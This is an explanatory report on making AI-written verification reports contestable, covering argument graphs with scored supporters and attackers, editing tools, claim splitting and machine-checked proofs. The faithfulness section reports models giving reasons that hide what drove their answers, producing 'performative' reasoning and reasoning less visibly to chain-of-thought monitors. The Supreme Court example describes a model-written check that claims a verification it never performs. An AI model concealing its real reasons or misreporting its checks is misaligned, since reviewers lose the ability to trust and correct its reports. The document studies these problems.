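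Freedman's team concluded that the method performed comparably with chain-of-thought, which is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence. But the last three columns suggest that the most useful number in the graph was the claim's starting score. For the two GPT models, adding arguments to the confidence score raised accuracy by zero to two points, while starting from 0.5 instead lowered it by seven to nine. The graph contains no argument for the starting score, so a reviewer can lower it but has no stated reason to object to.

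More recent results are less favourable. In November 2026 Han and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about who won a debate or court case, or how a discussion among Wikipedia editors ended. The model answered 74.4% correctly when asked directly and 75.6% with chain-of-thought, but argumentative LLMs got only 65.7% with the smaller graphs and 64.6% with the larger ones. Claims in this test started with a score of 0.5. The task also differs from verification, because an audience may well vote for the side with the weaker case.

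Han's team did better with graphs that they adapted to the task. Their system generates arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers and takes the starting score from a separate model that chooses between fixed answers. It reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the separate model alone. Where that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 wrong answers but introduced 33 new errors.

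Fact-checking experiments show a conflict between accuracy and editability. ArgRAG, which builds a QBAF from retrieved passages, correctly answered 68.7% of a set of questions with conflicting evidence, using ten passages per question. The language model got 78.2% by simply reading the same passages. Han's team raised this to 80.3% by telling the model which passages belonged to the grounded extension and how credible each one was. But in that design the language model gives the final answer, so a reviewer who removes a passage from the accepted set can no longer calculate the effect on the verdict and has to run the model again.

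Software can also extract a graph from an existing report. Cakar and Kristensson do this with risk assessments written by a team of AI agents. Their software splits the text into statements, then classifies pairs of statements as support, attack or neither. A reviewer can supply a list of facts, and the software flags each statement that a fact attacks. On short test essays, the classifier they deployed had an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false links lower the score. Many links in a long report would therefore be wrong, and its reviewer would need to correct links as well as arguments.

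### What an edit is guaranteed to do

Freedman's team also proved that DF-QuAD has two properties, which they call contestability properties. Both depend on whether an argument is *pro* or *con*. An argument is pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and con if the number is odd. The clerk's typing mistake is pro because it attacks an attacker.

- *Base score contestability:* raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it.
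- *Argument relation contestability:* adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

The same holds in reverse when a reviewer lowers a score or removes an argument at the edge of the graph. An edit therefore never moves the verdict in the wrong direction, a guarantee that someone who objects to a chatbot's answer in conversation does not have.

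Still, the guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because an edit may not change the score. If one supporter already has a strength of 1, the supporting side's combined strength is also 1, and further supporters add nothing. Freedman and colleagues show that quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version in which such edits do change the score, with exceptions at the ends of the scale.

An edit can also change the score without flipping the verdict. If the reviewer lowers the supplier's log from 0.8 to 0.7, the claim falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the verdict stands. This can be appropriate, since a well-supported verdict should survive a small correction. But a high starting score can make a report nearly immune to objections. If the model had started the claim at 0.9, the edit that took the log down to 0.5 would leave the claim at 0.81, and the attacking side's strength would have to exceed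 the supporting side's by more than 0.44 to flip the verdict.

The proofs also assume that each argument reaches the claim by a single path. Suppose a reviewer adds that the certificate records are unreliable. This weakens the argument from the shared number, but also any supporting argument that relies on the certificates. Whether the addition helps or harms the claim depends on which side was stronger. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives no guarantee for links that affect the claim by several paths, because they can either strengthen or weaken it.

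The properties hold for mistaken edits as well as sound ones. In an example from Freedman's team, a user notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects a wrong verdict. Mistakenly lowering the score of a sound attacking argument would make a correct verdict wrong just as reliably.

### Tools for editing

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider, add supporters and attackers, or type objections into a chat window for the software to turn into new arguments. They can also upload PDF documents for the model to draw on. To avoid overloading users, graphs are limited to two layers below the claim. But each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a full graph contains 73 arguments, probably too many for a manager to review in ten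 minutes. The application is a prototype, and the paper reports no user study.

Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, extend the idea from true-or-false claims to open conversation. Their chat system, released in November 2026, displays an argument map beside each answer. There are four types:

- Propositional maps connect logical formulas by named rules of inference.
- Toulmin maps, named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, separate a claim from its grounds, the *warrant* that makes the grounds relevant, the backing for the warrant, and possible rebuttals.
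- QBAFs contain scored supporters and attackers.
- Bayesian maps start from stated probabilities and derive others from them.

Users can have other language models check each map. When a map is complete, the software pauses the answer and sends the map to a panel of up to seven models. They vote on its syntax, validity, readability, completeness and calibration, and on how well it contrasts the alternatives. If a majority does not approve it, the original model repairs the map and the panel votes again, up to three times at the highest setting. The software shows the last version, even if the panel does not approve it, along with the votes and criticisms.

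Reviewers can edit only QBAFs and Bayesian maps, because the other two have no numbers to recompute. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper in the same month, and acceptance has a rating of 40% in the map. The researcher raises the score of an argument about available time from 0.60 to 0.90, which raises the rating to 52%. The software then sends the edit to the model and tells it to either adopt the edit or justify keeping the original map. The model adopts it, drops an objection that the researcher had answered in a note, and raises the rating to 63%.

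This instruction to adopt an edit or justify refusing it nearly meets the requirement that every objection get an answer. But it protects a sound report only if the model sometimes refuses an edit, and Nowak and colleagues do not report how often it does.

They did test, with the panel switched off, whether the maps make answers less accurate. The questions came from HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), HLE (expert-level academic questions, here only the multiple-choice ones), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps). In "Auto" mode the software picks the map type. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

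| Model and test | Chain of thought | Propositional | Toulmin | QBAF | Bayesian | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
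| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

Across the six rows, every type of map averages less than one point below chain-of-thought, which supports the conclusion that maps cause no systematic loss. The five-point drop for QBAFs with DeepSeek on StrategyQA is harder to dismiss, because StrategyQA's questions involve several unstated steps and so resemble verification more than questions about everyday scenes do.

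The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody has yet compared the panel's votes with human judgements of the same maps, or tested whether the maps help users find errors. Nowak's team planted no errors for users to catch, though they plan to. A tidy diagram might make a weak argument look more rigorous than a paragraph would.

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, pay more attention to the record of edits. In their proposed workflow, AI agents suggest labels for data from heating and cooling equipment, and a reviewer accepts, rejects, modifies or adds arguments before the label takes effect. The record would keep the reviewer's name, each edit and the reason for it, and the scores before and after. An auditor could recompute the outcome from the stored arguments without running a language model.

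In an invented example, an air-handling unit has a fault, and a failed sensor scores slightly higher as the explanation (0.907) than a loose mechanical linkage (0.839). One argument for the sensor cites a service bulletin that does not cover this unit's serial number. The reviewer rejects that argument and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's total drops to −1.016, which leaves the linkage as the higher-scoring explanation.

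The example also shows how design choices affect a reviewer's power. Akhtar and Freeman use a third formula, which gives an argument with no supporters or attackers a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. If a reviewer lowered the base score of a worthless argument like this to 0, its strength would still be 0.50. The reviewer would have to reject the argument to remove its influence. New arguments from reviewers enter at 0.85, higher than most of the agents' own. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that rejection is a strong action. They also say that their current software overwrites an argument when someone edits it twice, so a complete history is still only a proposal. They have not measured how the process affects the quality of decisions.

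Each of these edits corrects a single graph. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, which builds reusable graphs so that a correction can also apply to later cases.

### Disputing the link

In argumentative LLMs, an argument's base score covers both its truth and its relevance. This makes it hard to dispute only the inference from the shared certificate number, because a reviewer who lowers the score also seems to deny the plain fact that the number is shared.

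One solution is to give each link a weight between 0 and 1, and to multiply the strength of each supporter or attacker by this weight before combining the two sides. The finding about the certificates can then have a score of 1 and a weight of 0.6 on its link to the claim, which leaves the claim at 0.60, as before. A reviewer who knows that typing mistakes are common at this supplier can lower the weight to 0.2, which raises the claim to 0.80 without changing the finding's score. Separate scores may also improve accuracy. When Han and colleagues merged the two judgements in their debate system, its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.7%.

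*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses the inference in words instead. It uses Toulmin's scheme, so the rule that a repeated number means a missing test would appear as a warrant, and the reviewer could attach a rebuttal to it. The software keeps the arguments it extracted from the source documents in a fixed graph, and people work on a second one. The language model can only propose changes to this working graph, and a person must accept each change before it is added. This gives people more authority than they have in Glassbox, where the model writes the new map after an edit.

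Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the system. They distinguished a piece of evidence's role in an argument from its standing, which depends on factors such as its authority and how recent it is. They also felt that the fixed categories conflicted somewhat with how they normally work. A trial with four people cannot show whether such a graph leads to better corrections, but their comments suggest that a single score leaves out much of what experts consider.

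### Working backwards from a verdict

In the methods described so far, the reviewer changes a score or weight and the software computes the result. Yin and colleagues study the inverse problem of finding link weights that give a claim a desired strength. They call this the contestability problem.

A reviewer can't give the claim every possible strength by changing the weights. In the original supplier example, the log is at 0.8, the certificate argument is at 0.6, and both links have full weight. The claim reaches 0.90 if the reviewer ignores the certificate argument entirely and falls to 0.20 if they ignore the log instead. Yin's team proved that, for the standard formulas and graphs without loops, suitable weights exist for every value between these extremes.

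The algorithm finds the weights using *gradient-based relation attributions*, which measure how fast the claim's strength changes as the weight of one link changes. In the supplier example, the attribution is 0.4 for the log's link (0.5 × 0.8) and −0.3 for the certificate's (0.5 × 0.6, negative because the link is an attack). Raising the log's weight by 0.01 would raise the claim's strength by 0.004. The algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that brings the claim closer to its target, in proportion to the link's attribution, and keeps the weight between 0 and 1. It then recomputes the strengths and attributions and repeats until the claim is within 0.01 of the target. For a target of 0.45, it would leave the certificate's weight at its maximum and lower the log's to roughly 0.63.

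Yin's team tested this without human participants, on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments and on denser layered graphs with up to 904 links. The algorithm found suitable weights every time, though it occasionally had to restart. It took less than 1.5 seconds on average for the smaller graphs. The target in the first experiment was the midpoint of the attainable range, which is probably easier to reach than a value near the edge.

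*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to base scores. The method searches for score changes that put arguments in a desired order, such as "approve the loan" above "refuse the loan", favouring the smallest total change. It can restrict the changes to a chosen set of arguments. Sometimes no changes can produce the desired order.

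One objection to using such a tool on a verification report is that the reviewer starts from the verdict, when they should start from a fault in the report and work out what it means for the verdict. A purchasing manager who wants to keep the supplier could ask for a strength of 0.8, accept the weights the software finds, and then write a plausible reason for each. The finished graph would look just like the work of someone who had studied the log. It would also be hard to prove the new scores wrong, since the original ones were only a language model's estimates.

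In the main example in Yin's paper, a system rates a film at 0.827, a user would prefer 0.3, and the algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. This is reasonable for films, because a recommendation should fit the viewer's taste, but whether a supplier tested its products doesn't depend on the reviewer's taste.

In a graph of a hundred arguments, the algorithm can help someone cheat by spreading the change over dozens of links, each adjusted too little to attract attention. People hardly need an algorithm to cheat with a small graph, since anyone can move two sliders until the answer suits them. They can also rewrite the conclusion of an ordinary text, which may leave less trace.

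Restricting what reviewers may change would help more. An organisation could use the method of Kampik and colleagues to lock the scores that rest on documents and leave only matters of judgement open. It would have to choose the locked arguments before anyone knew the verdict, so that nobody could use the choice to cheat. It could also require a reason and a source for every edit, as Akhtar and Freeman propose, and record the target whenever someone used the search. A second reviewer who scored the disputed arguments without knowing the target might detect plausible reasons invented afterwards, which a log cannot expose.

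The inverse problem is probably most useful for finding out how fragile a verdict is. In the supplier example, the claim drops to the threshold if the log's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A reviewer who knows this can find out who filled in the log and when, and judge whether it deserves less than 0.6. The software identifies the evidence that matters most, and the reviewer changes the score only if that evidence warrants it. Fragility is still poorly understood for graphs that rank several hypotheses. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether existing formulas keep a ranking stable when scores change slightly.

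## Whether the reasons shown are the reasons that produced the verdict

A reviewer who edits an argument graph assumes that the arguments in it produced the verdict. Faithfulness is the match between the reasons a system shows and what determined its output, and it is supposed to be one of the main advantages of these graphs over ordinary AI-written text. Freedman and colleagues compare a graph to a decision tree, a model made entirely of explicit rules, so the rules it shows are the ones that determine its output.

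The argument for graphs goes like this:

1. A formula computes the verdict from the graph.
2. So the graph is a faithful explanation of the verdict.
3. So anyone who contests the graph contests the reasoning that produced the verdict.

### What the graph leaves out

Step 1 is true of argumentative LLMs, where simple arithmetic turns the scores into a verdict. It is only partly true of Glassbox, because the model can keep its answer after an edit if it justifies doing so. Step 2 is doubtful because the graph explains how the scores led to the verdict, but not where the scores came from. A decision tree for loans uses facts such as income, which someone measured independently, and applies the same rules to every applicant. In an argumentative LLM, the language model writes and scores new arguments for every claim, so it could reach an answer first and then produce arguments and scores to fit.

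The scoring prompt makes this possible because it shows the model the statement that each argument supports or attacks. A model that already leans towards "false" may give a supporting argument a low score for that reason alone.

Suppose the file on the supplier includes an email in which a manager complains that the supplier is unreliable. Without the email, the model would have scored the test log at 0.8 and the shared certificate number at 0.6, and the claim that the supplier tested every batch would have ended at 0.60. With the email, it scores the log at 0.5 and the certificate at 0.7. The claim comes to

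0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.40,

and the verdict goes against the supplier. The arithmetic is correct, but the email that decided the matter appears nowhere in the graph.

Step 3 is therefore partly right. A reviewer who thinks the log deserves 0.8 can raise its score, which brings the claim to 0.55 and reverses the verdict, whatever made the score low. But the edit doesn't remove the cause, so the email may lower the scores in next month's report too. If the model redraws the graph after an edit, as in Glassbox, it can also produce a new argument for the same conclusion. And the reviewer may never question the score, since 0.5 looks like a cautious judgement about a log.

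It is unclear how often the reasons shown differ from the reasons that produced the verdict. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show the model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation, and they plan to test how closely the two match. Freedman's accuracy figures offer indirect evidence of a gap. GPT-4o got fewer medical claims right when the claims started from a score of 0.5 than when they started from its own confidence. That confidence presumably drew on something the arguments left out.

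### Evidence from written reasoning

Most of the direct evidence concerns chain-of-thought. In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model's answer follows it, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used tests of this kind, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied them to newer models. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both showed that models frequently base an answer on the hint without mentioning it. The manager's email would work in the same way, although nobody added it as a test.

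Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each. A reviewer could check a report the same way by asking separately whether the supplier tested every batch and whether it missed one.

There is some dispute about what the hint tests measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model may leave out an influential hint because it has limited space, which would make the reasoning incomplete but not unfaithful. The distinction matters for understanding models but makes little difference to a reviewer, who can't contest a reason that isn't shown.

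Boppana and colleagues, also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that written reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model goes on producing it long after it has settled on its answer. This is the finding closest to the worry about argument graphs. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper does the calculation by writing it out, so the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. A report that had to reconcile hundreds of batch records step by step might be trustworthy for the same reason.

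That reassurance is getting weaker as models learn to reason more without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Later stages of training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had earlier reported safety researchers' observation that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. If a model can check a test log without writing out the steps, the steps in its report may be there only for the reader.

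*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link, across models and datasets, between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. It did find that the less certain a model was of its final answer, the less faithful its reasoning tended to be at that last step. The rank correlations between uncertainty and unfaithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. The stated reasons therefore tend to be least dependable in uncertain cases, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to examine.

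### Judging the justification on its own

There is a good case that none of this should worry a reviewer, because people often reach a conclusion one way and justify it another. An auditor might start looking at a supplier because of a rumour and then find two batches with the same certificate number. Nobody would dismiss the finding because of the rumour, or expect the audit file to describe the auditor's state of mind. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", in which someone arrives at an idea, from the "context of justification", in which they defend it.

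A faithful explanation might not be useful. If a model concluded that a supplier had skipped a test because a manager's email called the supplier unreliable, citing the email would explain the verdict faithfully but provide almost no evidence that the supplier had skipped the test. A complete account of the model's internal computation would also be faithful, but far too long to read. The company needs to know whether the supplier tested every batch, and on this view a report that proves it either way is sufficient.

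Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* proposes a system, TAIR ("Trustworthy AI Results"), built around this distinction. TAIR requires an AI system to respond to a question with both an answer and an evidence structure, which people or external tools can check without trusting the model. Checking the evidence should be much easier than producing it. The right kind of evidence depends on the subject and the user, so an auditor may need more than a layperson, and a sceptical user can keep asking for stronger evidence.

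In their first example, a user asks whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 says yes after running a short program that tries every possible divisor up to about 21,781. When the user wants better evidence, it supplies a Pratt certificate, which consists of the factorisation N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and the number a = 46,305,020. The user then checks two things:

- aᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.
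- a raised to the power (N − 1)/p does not, for p = 2, 3, 5 or 251.

Together these mean that the powers of a leave N − 1 different remainders when divided by N before they repeat. None of those remainders shares a factor with N. Since there are only N − 1 nonzero remainders, they include every number from 1 to N − 1, so N is prime. The user needs just five calculations to check this, which a computer does instantly, and it doesn't matter how Claude found a.

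The second example is less convincing. It concerns a US Supreme Court case about whether a woman who checks hotel websites for disabled access can sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. A language model turned 164 pages of legal briefs into a graph with 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 support links, then wrote a program to check it. The program tests whether every link connects two existing arguments. It also prints a message that it has verified the order in which the briefs appeared, but the code never compares their order. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to examine the code and decide whether they can trust the check, so they may well have noticed the missing comparison. The model then called the case close because 19 arguments favoured one side and 21 the other, but those totals only count the arguments it had extracted from each side's briefs.

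Even a flawless program could establish only that the graph is well formed. A lawyer who has picked a side in advance can write a coherent brief, quote every source accurately, and still leave out the precedent that defeats their argument. TAIR's partial remedy is an "analyst" model that goes through standard critical questions for each type of argument. For an argument from precedent, it would ask whether the new case is relevantly similar to the old one. This should catch familiar kinds of omission, but perhaps not the omission of a document the model never looked for. Bowers and Ludäscher present TAIR as a vision and have not yet evaluated it.

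### Proofs that a computer checks

The case for ignoring a justification's origin is strongest for machine-checked proofs. These are written in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. The checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

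Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme example. In 11 days, working largely on its own, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, so hardly anyone will read it through. But the theorem itself fits on one line, and a reader can see at a glance that it is the right statement: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2.

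The right statement to prove is harder to identify for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to small test programs to find crashes. These tests can only sample the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them up to a stated size.

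According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted the existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. Some of the programs had faults, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. At either length, a human reviewer could not read them all and does not need to.

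A reviewer can still contest what the proofs cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Suppose the company in the supplier example used one of these libraries to read test logs. The library could skip every tenth entry without crashing, and the theorem would still be true.

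The proofs also depend on mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. Keles approves of proving properties of compiled code, because nobody then has to trust the compiler, but says these models need checking too. Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification and assumptions, rather than writing proofs.

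Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. An error in the trusted base, the part that the proof checker accepts without proof, made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. A proof checker can't catch this, because a weaker theorem can still have a valid proof. Claude had also proved the stronger version along the way. The company found most of the problems only after it built a tool to help people audit the work.

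Public descriptions can also make a proof sound broader than it is. In October 2025 Succinct announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, another of its systems. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for "certain parts" of the system.

### Which reports need faithful reasons

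A reviewer can ignore how the AI system reached its verdict if the report contains a proof of the right property or a calculation the reviewer can repeat, as with PROVE's checks of clinical-trial tables. The same is true of a finding that something exists. If the finding is that two batches share a certificate number, the reviewer can look at both certificates, and it doesn't matter that an email prompted the search.

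If the system finds nothing wrong and gives no proof, the reviewer has to trust that it searched thoroughly, and the report's account of that search may be inaccurate. In software, Keles contrasts a bug report, which a person can check, with a claim that no bug of some kind exists.

Faithful reasons matter most when a verdict depends on how the system selected and weighed evidence, as in most policy reviews, risk assessments and peer reviews. An AI system that was biased against suppliers from one country could search their files more thoroughly and find a real but minor discrepancy in each. Every finding would be accurate, and a reviewer who read the reports one at a time could not notice the bias. People also can't correct the system for later cases without knowing what drives its verdicts.

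A reviewer can test the stated reasons in reports like these without access to the model's internals. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes changing the factors a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. In the supplier's case, the reviewer could give the second batch its own certificate number in a copy of the file, then run the system again, preferably several times because its output varies. If the verdict still goes against the supplier, the shared number was probably not decisive, although the system may have had a second reason that was enough by itself. Deleting the manager's email would be a better test, but only a reviewer who already suspected the email would think of it.

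## How finely a report should be divided for challenge

A reviewer who suspects that a report misjudged the shared certificate number has to object to some part of the report, which can be as large as the verdict or as small as one digit on one certificate. The size of that part affects how much the reviewer has to check and whether the person or system answering the objection can tell what to fix.

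### Six units

The table runs from coarse to fine, for a report which concludes that the supplier missed a test.

| Unit | Example of an objection | What it can repair | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The supplier did test every batch | The overall conclusion | Potentially the whole report |
| Section | The part on certificates never consulted the laboratory | A whole line of enquiry, including work left undone | Everything in the section, and what it omits |
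| Finding | These two batches have different numbers | One stated result and whatever depends on it | Usually one comparison between documents |
| Argument | A shared number is weak evidence of a missed test | The weight or relevance of one reason | A matter of judgement, perhaps with a call to the laboratory |
| Inference step | This assumes that a certificate covers only one batch | A hidden assumption or a faulty deduction | One short step, though a report may have hundreds |
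| Evidence item | The second certificate is a bad scan | A false, misread or outdated document | The original, or whoever issued it |

An objection to the verdict gives little idea of what went wrong. If a reviewer objects that the supplier did test every batch, the software may have misread a certificate, a clerk may have mistyped its number, or one certificate may cover two batches. Each of these needs a different correction. A reviewer who looks only at verdicts will also miss a bad inference behind a correct verdict, and let it through to next month's report.

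Smaller units are each quicker to check, but there are more of them. At one minute each, two hundred claims take more than three hours. Many findings can also depend on one small unit. If the test log is forged, every finding drawn from it fails.

### What small pieces lose

Automatic fact-checkers often split a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of deciding how finely to split, using a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One existing tool separates the population from the date and the exclusion. Someone who checks the figure alone against a total that includes the overseas departments will reject it, although the original sentence was right. Another tool keeps everything in one claim, so if the year is wrong,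 a correct population figure is rejected along with it.

TriQua attaches qualifiers to a core fact, and the language model that checks the fact marks which part is wrong. A fact with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, and a text's score is the share of its units that the evidence supports. If only the year is wrong, the sentence about France scores 2/3 instead of 0.

With the largest of several Qwen models, TriQua's scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT differed from human annotators' scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for the tool that separates everything and 0.090 for the one that keeps claims whole. The gain in accuracy is small. The format is more useful for contestation, because a reviewer can dispute the year without disputing the population.

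Splitting claims rigidly does more damage. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models divide claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence for each slot separately. On a set of mostly short factual claims, the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. When the model instead split each claim into only as many facts as it contained, accuracy was 93.3%, higher than with no splitting, so the fixed slots were the main problem.

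Splitting a claim can also hide an error that lies in no single part. Dey and Collomosse describe "patchwork aggregation", in which each part of a claim has support somewhere, but the supporting documents describe different events. Suppose a report claims that the laboratory tested batch 13 in March. One document shows that it tested batch 13, and another shows that it tested something in March, but it may have tested batch 13 in February. The reviewer can object only to the combination, so the report has to keep the full claim as a unit alongside its parts.

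Dividing a report into parts also requires a rule for combining the verdicts on them. In *DecMetrics* (2025), a claim counted as supported only if all its atomic facts were, and fact-checking became slightly less accurate, likely because some of the facts were inessential and hard to verify. If a checker correctly accepts 98% of true facts, and its mistakes are independent, a true claim with eight facts passes 85% of the time (0.98⁸). A report with two hundred facts, all true, passes less than 2% of the time, so reviewers would spend most of their effort on false alarms.

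There is probably no single best number of pieces to split a report into. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that splitting methods perform inconsistently across datasets because the datasets differ in how detailed the evidence needs to be. Where the text is split evidently matters too, since the paper's trained model improved on an earlier method's F1 score by two percentage points while producing almost the same number of pieces, about eight per text.

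### Findings that a reviewer can recalculate

PROVE, the tool that checks tables in clinical-trial reports, produces small findings but includes what a reviewer needs to test each one. Suppose a table says that 45 of 150 patients, or 32.1%, had a headache. The finding would contain:

- *what the tool checked:* whether the percentage equals 100 × 45/150;
- *what it observed:* 32.1%;
- *what it expected:* 30.0%;
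- *where:* the headache row of the side-effects table, in the column for the treated group.

The reviewer can dispute each entry on different grounds. The software may have misread the cell, or calculated the expected value from the wrong total because the table leaves out patients with missing data. The check may also not suit this table. Lu and colleagues also link every finding to the rule that produced it, so a reviewer can send an objection about a rule to whoever maintains it. Drug companies can add their own rules, such as one that the count in a subcategory must not exceed the count in the category above it.

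The location of an objection matters. The seven biostatisticians in the timed comparison often flagged a value near the incorrect one. They found 47% of the planted errors on average, and only 53% of their flags were on a planted error. If a reviewer objects to the cell next to an error, whoever replies will correctly say that the cell is right, and the error will stay in the report.

This format works when a finding has an expected value, such as one occurrence of each certificate number. It doesn't work for a complaint that the report gave a repeated number too much weight.

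### Small graphs for separate questions

Disputes about weight need arguments, and a long report needs some way to keep them manageable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give each question its own section and small argument graph in their system for checking images and videos that circulate online, described in *Contestable Multi-Agent Debate with Arena-based Argumentative Computation for Multimedia Verification*. They built it for the Grand Challenge on Multimedia Verification (2026), a competition open to human, automated and mixed methods. In their *task description*, the organisers ask for a report on where and when someone recorded the material, who is involved, why someone might have made or shared it, and whether it is authentic. A team that fails to verify something must say whether the data were ambiguous, the attempt was inconclusive, or the team lacked the tools or expertise.

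The system works as follows:

1. Software extracts descriptions of important frames, visible text and technical data from a video. For an image, it searches the web for earlier copies and related pages.
2. A planning agent divides the case into six claims: what the material shows, where, when, who, why, and whether it is authentic. Each claim becomes a section of the report.
3. A research agent gathers evidence and keeps only the few most relevant items for each claim.
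4. Each item becomes an "argument card" with a short text, a stance for or against the claim, its source, a reason why it matters, and a base score. The score combines the source's reliability, agreement with other sources, agreement between picture, sound and text, and relevance.
5. The cards for each claim form a small QBAF in which the claim starts at 0.5. The software links two arguments to each other only in obvious cases, such as when a file's metadata contradicts a reported date. It then computes the claim's strength with the quadratic energy formula.

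Language models often give high scores to both sides. When a supporter and an attacker have similar base scores, the system uses another model to pick the stronger one. The system then adds β(2w − 1) to each argument's score, where w is the share of these comparisons the argument won and β is a small constant. With β = 0.1, winning three comparisons out of four adds 0.05, and losing three out of four subtracts 0.05. To save computation, the system makes these comparisons only in ambiguous sections.

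These adjustments are harder to contest than the arguments. The system shows reviewers the arguments, their sources and scores, and how each affects the claim, but Nguyen and colleagues don't list the judging model's reasons among the items shown. A reviewer who disagrees with the judgement may therefore have no specific reasoning to dispute.

If a claim's final score is between 0.45 and 0.55, the system marks the section as uncertain and sends it to a stronger model or a person. The supplier's claim would score about 0.52 under this formula, so its section would be treated the same way. In every section, reviewers can accept, reject or edit an argument, or add one with evidence. The software then recalculates the scores and logs the change.

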